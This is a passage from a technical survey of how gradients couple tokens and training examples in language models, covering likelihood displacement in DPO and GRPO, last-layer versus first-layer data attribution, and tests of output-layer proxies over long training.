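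Including a case with a known answer also helps. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on a test example raised that example's log-likelihood more than fine-tuning on a random example did in 98.49% of cases. The equivalent here is to mask the candidate itself. If the candidate has a positive advantage, the effect should almost always be positive. If it often isn't, the step is too large or the measurement too noisy to support conclusions about weaker effects.

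The most informative tokens would be those that the full gradient selects and the proxy doesn't. Masking them separately would show how much the proxy misses, and listing them would show what kind of connection. If most were occurrences of the candidate's own token, the claim about sparse coupling would still hold, and the proxy would just have ranked some of them too low. If many were different tokens with related meanings, the claim would be true of the output layer but not of the whole model.

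## Judging last-layer scores by what full training does

The sign and masking tests compare a head-only update with a full one. Cheng and colleagues took their proxy from earlier research that tests the last layer differently. In that work, researchers combine hidden states and prediction errors into a score for each training example, then check whether the score predicts how full training changes the probability of the answers that should become more likely.

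### Hidden states as free variables

The theory behind these scores uses the trainable form of the unconstrained features model, which is usually justified on the grounds that a large enough network could produce almost any hidden state. For different texts, this model gives the same coupling as a head-only update, but the two can differ in direction when two tokens compete after the same text.

Suppose a model has the hidden state (0.25, −1.25) after a prompt, and the output-layer rows are (4, 0) for "No", (6, 2) for "Never" and (−4, 0) for "Yes". "No" has a probability of about 0.79, and the other two have about 0.11 each. A DPO step pushes "No" up and "Never" down with equal weight. If the hidden state stays fixed, the log-probability of "No" rises by 0.52 per unit of step size and that of "Yes" falls by 1.11.

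If the hidden state can move, the step also shifts it along the difference between the rows for "No" and "Never", which is (−2, −2). This shift lowers the scores of "No" by 8 and "Never" by 16, and raises "Yes" by 8. With both effects included, "No" falls by 0.33 and "Yes" rises by 14.0, so a head-only update gets both directions wrong.

Razin and colleagues derive the general rule for one prompt with one-token answers. With a fixed hidden state, the log-probability of the preferred token y⁺ changes at a rate proportional to

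(1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) ‖h‖²

where y⁻ is the rejected token. This is never negative, so a small head-only step on such a prompt cannot make the preferred answer less likely. Letting the hidden state move adds terms that depend on the output-layer rows. These can be negative when the rows for the two answers point in similar directions. In full DPO training on a single prompt, the preferred token lost at least 0.21 of its probability in every run, across OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. An output-layer proxy would therefore miss the effect in the simplest case where researchers have observed it.

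### A score for preference pairs

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred answers' log-probability. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

For longer answers, the theory adds a term for every pair of positions. Each term is the familiar product of hidden-state similarity and error similarity, which comes from the gradient of the output layer. Razin and colleagues found that the error similarities were mostly positive, so they replaced them all with 1 and dropped the terms that depend on the output-layer rows. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

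CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states used to predict the preferred answer's tokens, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first product estimates how much training against the rejected answer also lowers the preferred answer's probability. The second estimates how much training on the preferred answer raises that probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data.

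The score partly depends on the lengths of the two answers. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a pair with n⁺ preferred and n⁻ rejected tokens would score n⁺n⁻ − (n⁺)², which is positive whenever the rejected answer is longer. Real hidden states are similar enough for this to matter. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between the two answers' hidden states were positive, and high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. A length-normalised version divides the first term of the score by n⁺n⁻ and the second by (n⁺)², so identical unit vectors would score zero whatever the answer lengths.

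To test the original score, Razin and colleagues took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained the full model with DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the changes in the preferred answers' log-probability followed exactly the order the score predicted, from increases in the low-scoring groups to large decreases in the high-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the inner product of their last hidden states, did not predict displacement.

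This is good evidence because training could change every parameter and the test measured the quantity the theory describes. It suggests that the output-layer term is informative for long answers, even though it fails for a single token. The test compares widely spaced groups, so it doesn't show how well the score ranks individual pairs. Ranking pairs by n⁻ − n⁺ alone would show how much of the score's success comes from length.

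### Filtering the pairs

Razin and colleagues next used the score to prevent harm, returning to the setting where DPO had made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model had written two answers, and a judge model had labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so training often made one refusal more likely and a similar one less likely. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell by more.

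When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead. Training on the full dataset with a supervised term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less.

The amount of data might explain part of this result. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more, so perhaps any small subset would have been harmless. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would test that. The earlier experiment makes this explanation less likely, because its groups were all the same size and still differed greatly.

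Selecting pairs by their labels is a stronger alternative to using the score. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs of the same type, so someone could keep just the mixed pairs without computing any hidden states. Razin and colleagues trained separately on the two kinds of same-type pair, and refusal rates dropped both times. That supports the claim that similar answers cause the damage, but it doesn't show whether the score adds anything beyond the labels.

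### Lazy displacement in GRPO

Deng and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GRPO. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where a correct answer's probability falls or barely rises after training.

For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were correct and some were not. They took one GRPO step on that question alone, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and reset the model before the next question. Resetting prevents one question's update from affecting another's measurement, but it also means the test does not measure the coupling between questions that occurs in ordinary batches.

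In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to many questions became less likely. In two Qwen models, many correct answers became barely more likely. Removing the incorrect answers from the update raised the gain in likelihood several-fold for many of the worst-affected questions, but reduced it for some others. The incorrect answers responsible for the smallest gains were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format.

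To predict which questions would suffer, Deng and colleagues derived the Group Weighted Hidden Embedding Score (GWHES). For one correct answer it is

a⁻ Σ ⟨h_k, h_m⟩⟨r_k, r_m⟩ − a⁺ Σ ⟨h_k, h_n⟩⟨r_k, r_n⟩

where k runs over the answer's own tokens, m over the tokens of all incorrect answers, and n over the tokens of all correct answers, including this one. The weights a⁺ and a⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative advantages. Unlike CHES, the score keeps the error similarities.

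Apart from its sign and a scale factor, GWHES is the change in log-probability that the output-layer term predicts. The derivation starts by letting the hidden states vary freely, but the final score drops every term that comes from moving them. Deng and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that hidden states contain the contribution of all earlier parameters. That is true of their current values, but the score leaves out how training changes them.

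The derivation also assumes that all answers begin with different tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the correct and incorrect answers both begin "To determine", so the free hidden states they share would add further terms, as in the example with "No" and "Never".

Even so, high scores coincided with many of the affected questions. For the DeepSeek model, 5 of the 10 highest-scoring questions were among the 10 with the smallest likelihood gains, out of 57 questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 6 of the top 10 were, out of 47 questions. A random ranking would match at least that well about 1% of the time for DeepSeek and 0.3% for Qwen. But the score and the likelihood change are both sums over tokens, so answer length could produce some of the overlap. Ranking by length would therefore be a harder baseline than ranking at random.

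### Softening the penalty on selected tokens

The same formula can score each token in an incorrect answer by how much penalising it should lower the probability of the correct answers. Deng and colleagues call this score the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). Many high-scoring tokens, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in a question about odd primes, belonged to correct steps.

For each correct answer, the method averages how strongly the answer's tokens support the group of correct answers. The threshold is the lowest of these averages multiplied by a constant. When a token in an incorrect answer scores above this threshold, the method multiplies its penalty by a factor below 1. In the benchmark runs, this factor was 2|0.5 − p|, where p is the share of correct answers. If two of eight answers are correct, the selected tokens keep half of their penalty, and if four are correct,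 they keep none.

In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens improved the likelihood change for every question shown. Removing it from equally many random tokens in the same answers, as a control, gave much smaller gains. This is the best evidence for the score, because a general reduction in penalties can't explain the difference. However, the difference may simply be due to the selected tokens having larger gradients than the random ones. Matching the two sets on gradient size would test this.

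### From likelihoods to benchmark scores

Better benchmark results are weaker evidence for such a score, because benchmark accuracy and the likelihood of correct answers can move in opposite directions. Training on correct answers alone often gave much larger likelihood gains in the single-update test. But in a full training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

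NTHR raised the same average to 41.9%. It also beat ordinary GRPO in the other four comparisons in the main results, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest of these gains was on Qwen2.5-3B, where the average rose from 33.9% to 36.3%. All of that gain came from the AMC benchmark, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests the benchmark has 40 problems, so the rise amounts to about five more correct answers. The average over the other four benchmarks fell from 33.6% to 33.5%.

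An ablation by Deng and colleagues tests whether the choice of tokens matters, but it has the same weakness. When they softened the penalty on every token of the incorrect answers, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell to 40.0%, below ordinary GRPO. The whole drop came from AMC, where the model solved about three fewer problems, and the average over the other four benchmarks rose slightly, so the result is only weak evidence that choosing the right tokens matters. The random-token control, which was informative about likelihoods, would be a more useful test here, with several training runs for each method.

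### Likelihood loss in search agents

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, a later paper by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), extends the theory to models that call a search engine while answering. GRPO often collapses in this setting, with the reward dropping to zero. The researchers repeated the single-update test at several points in the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct answers became less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

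The likelihood of correct answers began falling around step 60 of the run, while the reward was still rising. The researchers attribute much of this fall to GRPO penalising good searches in incorrect answers along with the mistakes that followed. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect answers opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search.

The paper's remedy adds a penalty to the loss when an answer has a non-negative advantage but the total log-probability of one of its steps, such as a search query, falls. The penalty counts only the tokens whose log-probability fell. Ordinary GRPO collapsed around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0%.

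The response to the penalty weight is good evidence that preventing likelihood loss stabilises training. It does not support the hidden-state score, because the method measures falls in likelihood directly and never computes the score. Deng and colleagues could also train for longer than the GRPO baseline, which was an earlier paper's best checkpoint before collapse, so any other method that prevented collapse might have produced a similar accuracy gain.

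### The cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues view the interaction between correct and incorrect answers more positively. Their cancellation hypothesis is that opposing pushes cancel for tokens that both kinds of answer share, while tokens more specific to correct answers keep a net upward push. If so, GRPO gives useful credit to individual tokens even though it scores only whole answers.

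Let m_i measure how strongly answer i pushes the model in some direction, and let A_i be its advantage. The total push is Σ A_i m_i. Since the advantages for a prompt sum to zero, a direction that all the answers share equally gets no push. With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. Suppose m_i is 1 for answers that contain a certain phrase and 0 for the rest. If all eight answers contain the phrase, the total push is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If both correct answers and only one incorrect answer contain it, the total is about +2.89.

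This argument applies to the gradient of any set of parameters. Cheng and colleagues rely on the output-layer proxy only when they claim that the interactions occur mainly between uncertain occurrences of the same token. Evidence for cancellation therefore doesn't necessarily support the proxy.

One test estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling 256 continuations from just after a given token and 256 from just before it, then comparing how often each set reached the correct answer. The researchers divided the difference by one minus the token's probability, because some continuations in the second set would choose the same token anyway. Tokens that GRPO boosted had higher values on average than those it suppressed, in both correct and incorrect answers. This comparison is a more direct test than a benchmark score of whether the updates assign credit usefully.

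Cheng and colleagues then made two changes to how training software groups answers. By default, the software can split answers to the same prompt across different updates. The first change keeps those answers together. The second delays an update until the batch has enough correct and incorrect answers, which meant equal numbers of each for two of the three models. The table gives the average score over six mathematics benchmarks.

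| Model | Default | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The 7.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is hard to interpret because the default run collapsed during training. Much of the gain may come from avoiding that collapse, whatever caused it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain was 1.7 points, and two of the six benchmarks got worse.

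Both changes also do more than encourage cancellation between shared tokens. Keeping a prompt's answers together makes their advantages sum to zero within each update, which could reduce noise even if no two tokens were coupled through the output layer. Balancing the rewards discards some answers, which changes what the model learns from. A fair control would discard the same number of answers without balancing the rewards.

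In another experiment, the researchers put correct and incorrect answers into separate updates, and performance dropped substantially. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but a simpler explanation would also account for it: updates made up entirely of penalties may be harmful in themselves. A more specific test would fix the number of correct and incorrect answers in each update and vary only how many uncertain tokens those answers share. If performance depended on that overlap, it would support the specific coupling that the proxy describes.

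The corresponding test for NTHR would soften the same number of tokens in every run and change only the rule that selects them. One run could select tokens by the output-layer score, another by the full-gradient coupling, and a third by whether they also appear in a correct answer. If the third run did as well as the first, the hidden states would have added nothing to the selection. If the full-gradient run did much better than the output-layer run, the omitted body term would matter for training as well as for one-step predictions.

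## Choosing layers when tracing a model's behaviour to training examples

Data attribution ranks a model's training examples by how much each one affected a given output. For example, a developer whose chatbot gives a toxic reply might look for the hundred training conversations that contributed most to it. The calculation resembles the one for coupling between tokens, but covers a whole training run instead of one batch. Many attribution methods use the gradients of a single layer, and researchers disagree about which layer to use.

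### Coupling summed over a training run

TracIn, a widely used attribution method from 2020, compares the gradients of two examples at several checkpoints saved during training. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, give the score for a training example x and a test example x′. Apart from a minus sign, it is

TracIn(x, x′) = Σ_c η_c ⟨∇ℓ_c(x), ∇ℓ_c(x′)⟩

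where ℓ_c is the loss at checkpoint c and η_c is the learning rate at that point. In this form, a positive score means that training on x should lower the loss on x′.

Each inner product in this sum is a coupling. A language model's loss on a text is minus the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is minus the sum of the token gradients g_j. The minus signs cancel in the inner product, which leaves Σ_j Σ_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩, the total coupling between the tokens of one text and the tokens of the other. If this total is 4 at an early checkpoint with a learning rate of 0.1, and −1 at a later one with a learning rate of 0.05, the TracIn score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.35. The later checkpoint alone would give a negative score.

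The split into an output-layer term and a body term therefore applies at every checkpoint. TracIn-Last, the last-layer version of the score, keeps only the product of hidden-state similarity and error similarity. Like the coupling formula, TracIn assumes plain gradient descent.

Researchers usually attribute behaviour using only one layer to save computation. The saving is largest for influence functions, an older method that also multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. In a small text classifier, Yeh and colleagues needed 3.52 seconds per training example to prepare influence functions for a layer with 6,400 parameters, and only 0.002 seconds for the last layer, which had 440.

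Saving compute is a weaker reason to leave layers out than it used to be. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that uses the same kind of factorisation for every linear layer. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token position, of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The inner product of two texts' gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of positions, which the library can compute without writing out either gradient in full. With compressed gradients, the library ran three attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs.

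The output layer still has the advantage of being the only layer that doesn't need backpropagation. For any layer, storing the factors takes less space than storing the full gradient only if the text is short enough. For the output layer of Llama-3-8B, the limit is about 3,970 tokens.

### The 2022 case against the last layer

Yeh and colleagues argued that last-layer scores suffer from a "cancellation effect". Many training examples have large gradients for the same parameters but push them in opposite directions, so the parameters barely move. Each of these examples still gets a large score, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered.

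Their measure of this effect, the cancellation ratio, divides the total size of the individual gradients by the distance the parameters moved:

C(W) = Σ_c Σ_i η_c ‖∂ℓ(x_i)/∂W_c‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖

Suppose two examples push one parameter by +5 and −4.9, and push another by +0.3 and +0.2. The first parameter moves by 0.1 and has a ratio of 9.9/0.1 = 99. The second moves by 0.5 and has a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1.

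This idea differs from the cancellation hypothesis about GRPO, which holds that opposing gradients help training rather than distort a score, so evidence for one does not support the other.

To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples that ranked highest for a given test example, retrained the model, and measured how its score for the correct class changed. Removing helpful examples should lower that score, and removing harmful ones should raise it. In a small convolutional network that sorted news stories by topic, the first layer had a cancellation ratio of 1,863 and the last layer 2,966. Removing the examples ranked as most helpful using the first layer lowered the score for the correct class by an average of 0.077, compared with 0.016 using the last layer. Removing the examples ranked as most harmful using the last layer also lowered the score, instead of raising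 it.

They then compared the last layer with the input embedding in BERT models, removing between 10 and 100 examples at a time and averaging over ten retraining runs. On a dataset of toxic comments, removing the examples ranked as helpful lowered the score for the correct class by 0.100 with the embedding ranking and by 0.013 with the last-layer ranking. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, removing 60 examples with the embedding ranking had more effect than removing 5,000 with the last-layer ranking. The advantage was much less certain in RoBERTa, where the two rankings differed by about 1 to 1.5 standard errors.

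The embedding works well even though its gradient is nonzero only in the rows of words that appear in the text. Two texts can therefore affect each other through the embedding only if they share a word or a marker such as the start token. But the gradient for a shared word also depends on how the text uses the word, because it passes back through the whole body. For "not", the gradients of two examples had an inner product of 0.34 when both used it as a negation and −0.05 when one used it in "not only".

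Yeh and colleagues also found that last-layer rankings were nearly the same for unrelated test examples, which may be a bigger problem than cancellation. On the toxicity data, the most helpful training comment for a test comment was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of the 40 test comments. Of the top 100 examples by TracIn-Last, 49 were also in the top 100 by size of prediction error alone, but only 22 were in the top 100 by hidden-state similarity. We would expect this if the hidden states were almost parallel, as Tomihari and Sato found in RoBERTa. The similarity factor would then be nearly constant, and examples with large errors would rank highest for every test example.

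Yeh and colleagues studied only models trained to produce a classification score, and they state that the problem may not arise with generative outputs or when only the last layer is trained. Generative models could differ because their errors point in more varied directions. In a two-class model that gives the correct class a probability p, the error vector is (1 − p, −(1 − p)) or its negative, so all examples with the same label have errors in the same direction. A language model's error has an entry for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and most pairs of positions have errors that barely overlap. The error factor can therefore separate examples in a language model even when the hidden states cannot.

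### The 2025 reply

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (November 2025), Vitel and Chhabra challenged both the cancellation ratio and the preference for the first layer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B on eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark, after flipping 20% of the training labels. They scored up to 4,500 training examples per dataset by their influence on a validation set, using the gradients of the embedding, the classification head or one of four groups of attention layers. They then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained the model and measured its test accuracy. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

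The cancellation ratio was a poor guide to which scores worked. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers in the three models Vitel and Chhabra report. The parameter with a ratio of 99 in the earlier example may explain why. If its push of +5 comes from a correctly labelled example and its push of −4.9 from a mislabelled one, the parameter has severe cancellation but separates the two examples very well. They prove that such cases exist, but also note that high-cancellation parameters can make the separation worse.

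The share of mislabelled examples among those removed was a better guide. Its rank correlations with accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 when the influence scores were averaged. But a researcher can calculate this share only if they know which examples are mislabelled, for instance because they planted the errors.

With averaged scores, early and middle attention layers usually worked best in the larger models, and the classification head was usually among the worst. In RoBERTa-Large, however, TracIn worked best with the embedding, and two other methods worked best with later attention layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, no layer beat removing examples at random.

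Vitel and Chhabra also tried combining the scores by voting. Each validation example gives the most votes to the training example with the lowest score, one fewer to the next, and so on. They then remove the training examples with the most votes. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B with TracIn, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Gradients used | Averaged scores | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 74.2 | 77.6 |
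| Layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 |

Removing examples at random gave 73.6. Using the classification head did worse than that when the researchers averaged scores, but with voting it did about four points better than random and came within one point of the best layers. Most of the apparent difference between layers came from how the researchers combined the scores. A few validation examples with very large gradients can dominate an average, while voting gives every example the same number of votes.

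Voting also ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong, but this alone does not explain the improvement. A method that summed ranks ignored them too, and the classification head reached only 70.6 with it. When Vitel and Chhabra replaced TracIn's inner product with cosine similarity, the head stayed below random removal even with voting.

The two papers test somewhat different things. Yeh and colleagues removed at most a few thousand examples to change the prediction for one test example, while Vitel and Chhabra removed nearly a third of the data to improve overall accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embedding frozen during fine-tuning, so its gradients corresponded to updates that were never applied, which may have put the first layer at a disadvantage.

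The results do not support a general rule that the first layer is best or that the last layer is useless. They also do not show how well a language model's output layer works, because the "last" layer in both sets of retraining experiments was a small classification head. Vitel and Chhabra examined generative training data for two models and found that early layers and the last attention layers gave weaker scores than the layers in between. However, that test checked whether a score matched training examples to test examples of the same category, and did not involve retraining.

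### Retraining as the reference

The most direct way to check an attribution score is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and seeing what changes. Repeating this for many examples gives a list of real effects to compare with the scores, usually by rank correlation.

Removing one training example often changes a model less than changing the random seed does, so Yeh and colleagues removed groups of examples and averaged over ten runs. This took 48,000 fine-tuning runs for each of the two smaller datasets, or 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours per dataset at their estimate of 10 to 20 minutes per run. Another approach is to train on many random subsets and check whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predict the resulting model's output. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *DATE-LM* that this still takes hundreds of training runs, which makes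 it impractical for large models.

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for one epoch on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time and keeping everything else fixed, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. They used 32-bit precision because the changes were so small.

On GPT-2, the best method used gradients from the whole model and accounted for AdamW's running averages and rescaling. It had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the real changes. MAGIC, a competing method, reached 0.833 and took longer. Both correlations are high, but the run had only 16 training steps, and an example's effect may be harder to predict over thousands of steps.

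Liu and colleagues also tested a reduced version that used a random sample of gradient entries from every layer. Increasing the sample from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer raised the correlation in all three models but took longer. Such a sample approaches the full result as it grows, whereas an output-layer proxy still leaves out the body of the model, however precisely it measures the output layer. The main comparison did not include an output-layer method, so it does not measure the effect of this omission. Adding one, in a model with untied embeddings, would be among the most useful tests of the proxy.

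### Hidden states against gradients

Because retraining takes so much computation, Jiao and colleagues mostly test attribution methods on practical tasks. Their benchmark includes a last-layer method that compares two examples by the cosine similarity of their hidden states at the final token. Like the CHES score, this method leaves out the prediction errors, so a good result for it only indirectly supports using an output-layer gradient.

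In one task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well each method could find them. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 or less for a random one. They then made the task harder by adding safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The table compares the hidden-state method with the cosine similarity of gradients.

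| Model | Hidden states | Gradients | Hidden states, with refusals added | Gradients, with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.584 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.686 | 0.597 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.585 | 0.442 |

Hidden states did better than gradients every time, but both methods got worse when the refusals were added. The score for WildGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to style even when the intent behind two texts differs.

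Gradients did better than hidden states at tracing a fact in a model's answer to the training examples that taught it. The researchers replaced names in the training data with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a method could not succeed just by matching words. In Pythia-1B, the top 50 results from gradients contained 49% of the relevant examples, and those from hidden states contained 38%. The gap was about three percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B, and in Llama-3.1-8B both methods found about 63%.

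When used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, hidden states again led to higher scores than gradients on all three target benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. But three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on the same benchmarks, so this is weak evidence for either method. The gradient method also took nearly twice as much computation.

A method can find unsafe text by recognising the category, without estimating how any training example affected the model. Good results on these tasks therefore don't show that hidden states measure influence better. Showing that would require a retraining test, and the two kinds of test could favour different methods.

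### When the full gradient follows the wrong property

Even if an output-layer proxy matches the full gradient perfectly, it could still rank training examples by something the researcher doesn't care about. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether similar gradients reflect similar tasks or similar answer formats in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. Task and format usually go together. For example, tests of factual knowledge often use multiple-choice questions.

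In work from September 2026, researchers separated subject matter from answer format by rewriting five benchmarks in seven formats each. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, a choice among four options, and structured output in JSON. An arithmetic question could then have the same format as a history question, and the same question could appear in different formats. For each of the 35 datasets, the researchers computed gradients for 64 examples, and they averaged the cosine similarity over pairs of examples from different datasets.

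Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls these averages towards zero. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average similarity between two datasets by the square root of the product of the average similarities within each. If the average similarity is 0.10 within each dataset and 0.04 between them, the corrected figure is 0.04 / √(0.10 × 0.10) = 0.4.

The corrected similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, but about zero between versions of the same benchmark in different classes, no higher than between unrelated datasets. This pattern held in eight models from four families, and from early pretraining to the end of post-training.

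The researchers also looked at examples that LESS, a popular gradient-based method, had selected for instruction tuning. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. When the target was BBH, a set of reasoning problems, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common.

Kim and colleagues excluded the embedding and the output layer from their gradients so that shared answer tokens alone could not produce the similarity. Their result therefore applies to the layers between them. An output-layer proxy would probably follow the format at least as closely, because its error factor is largest when two positions have the same likely tokens, and multiple-choice answers all use the same few letters.

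The gradients may still correctly predict how training examples affect the loss. Training on history questions with letter answers may make a model better at arithmetic questions with letter answers, by teaching it to reply with a letter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores. Retraining without the history questions could then confirm that those questions deserve their high ranking, but a developer looking for the examples that taught arithmetic would still have the wrong list.

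The developer could trace the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct letter and a wrong one, instead of the log-probability of the correct letter alone. A training example that raises the log-probability of every letter equally has no effect on this difference, so it would no longer rank highly just for its format. The developer could also repeat the attribution with the same questions rewritten to require a different kind of answer. Training examples that rank near the top in both versions are more likely to be there for their content.

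## Checking the proxy over long training

The sign and masking tests compare single steps, but attribution scores add up effects over a whole training run. Many researchers want to use an output-layer proxy to explain a model that has already trained for thousands of steps. They need evidence from long runs, because a proxy can match the direction of every step and still be wrong about the result.

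### Why agreement on one step need not last

Suppose the output layer changes a token's log-probability by 0.010 at every step, up on odd steps and down on even ones, while the body raises it by 0.002 each time. The total change is +0.012 on odd steps and −0.008 on even ones, so the output layer's contribution has the correct sign at every step. Over 100 steps, however, the output layer's contributions cancel out, so the proxy predicts no net change, while the body raises the log-probability by 0.2.

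Cheng and colleagues found that sign agreement stayed near 0.7 throughout training. This does not rule out such a case, because they compared one step at a time. Their result suggests that the proxy describes the next step about as well late in training as early on.

Long runs also bring back a term that we can ignore for a small step. Between any two checkpoints, the change in a token's score ℓ is

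Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

where h and w are the hidden state and the token's output-layer row at the earlier checkpoint. In the three-token model from earlier, the hidden state was (2, 1) and the row for "yes" was (1, 0), which gave a score of 2. Suppose training changes the hidden state by (−0.3, 0.2) and the row by (0.1, 0.1). The first term is −0.3, the second is +0.3 and the third is −0.01. The output layer alone predicts a rise of 0.3, but the score actually falls by 0.01.

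The third term grows faster than the others. If both changes were ten times as large, the three terms would be −3, +3 and −1. If both were a tenth as large, the terms would be −0.03, +0.03 and −0.0001. One small step is therefore a poor test of the third term, which can matter a great deal by the end of training.

### The output layer's share and a separate head-only run

The +0.3 in this example is the output layer's share of a run that trained everything. A separate head-only run would usually change the row by a different amount. Under matched conditions, the output layer moves equally far in both runs on the first step. The runs diverge from the second step on because the head-only run leaves every correction to the output layer, while in the full run the body also reduces the prediction errors and changes the hidden states that multiply them.

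The classifier's norm can differ greatly between ordinary fine-tuning and training the classifier alone. Tomihari and Sato measured it for RoBERTa on two language-understanding datasets, before training and after each kind of training.

| Dataset | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.951 | 0.960 | 24.8 |
| RTE | 0.776 | 0.784 | 31.0 |

On CB, the norm grew over 2,000 times as much when the classifier was trained alone as it did in full fine-tuning. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers fitted the classifier alone by logistic regression instead of training it for the same number of steps. The norm also doesn't measure changes in the direction of rows. Even so, the classifier-only weights would have given a very poor estimate of how the classifier changes in full fine-tuning.

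Reinforcement learning adds another difference, because each model trains on answers it generates. After the first update, a head-only run and a full run start to train on different text. Replaying the full run's answers in the head-only run removes this difference, but the head-only model then learns from answers it might not have generated. If the aim is to forecast what full training will do, it is worth running the head-only model both with its own answers and with the replayed ones.

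### Swapping output layers between checkpoints

To find the output layer's share of a finished run, a researcher can combine the hidden states of one checkpoint with the output layer of another. He and colleagues, who introduced this test in October 2026, call it a readout swap. For the example above, the four combinations give these scores for "yes":

| | Old output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|
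| Old hidden state | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| New hidden state | 1.70 | 1.99 |

The new output layer adds 0.30 to the score with the old hidden state and 0.29 with the new hidden state. The difference between these figures is the third term of the identity. When that term is large, the output layer's share depends on which hidden state is used, so a report should give both figures.

He and colleagues paired the swaps with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states to find out whether those states contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds where the model's own output layer fails, the hidden state contains the information but the output layer does not turn it into the right answer.

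They found such a gap early in the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. On 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", the probe was nearly perfect by step 512 of 143,000, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Output layers from other intermediate checkpoints did no better with the same hidden states. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone also stayed near chance, so the first probe's accuracy did not come from the words alone.

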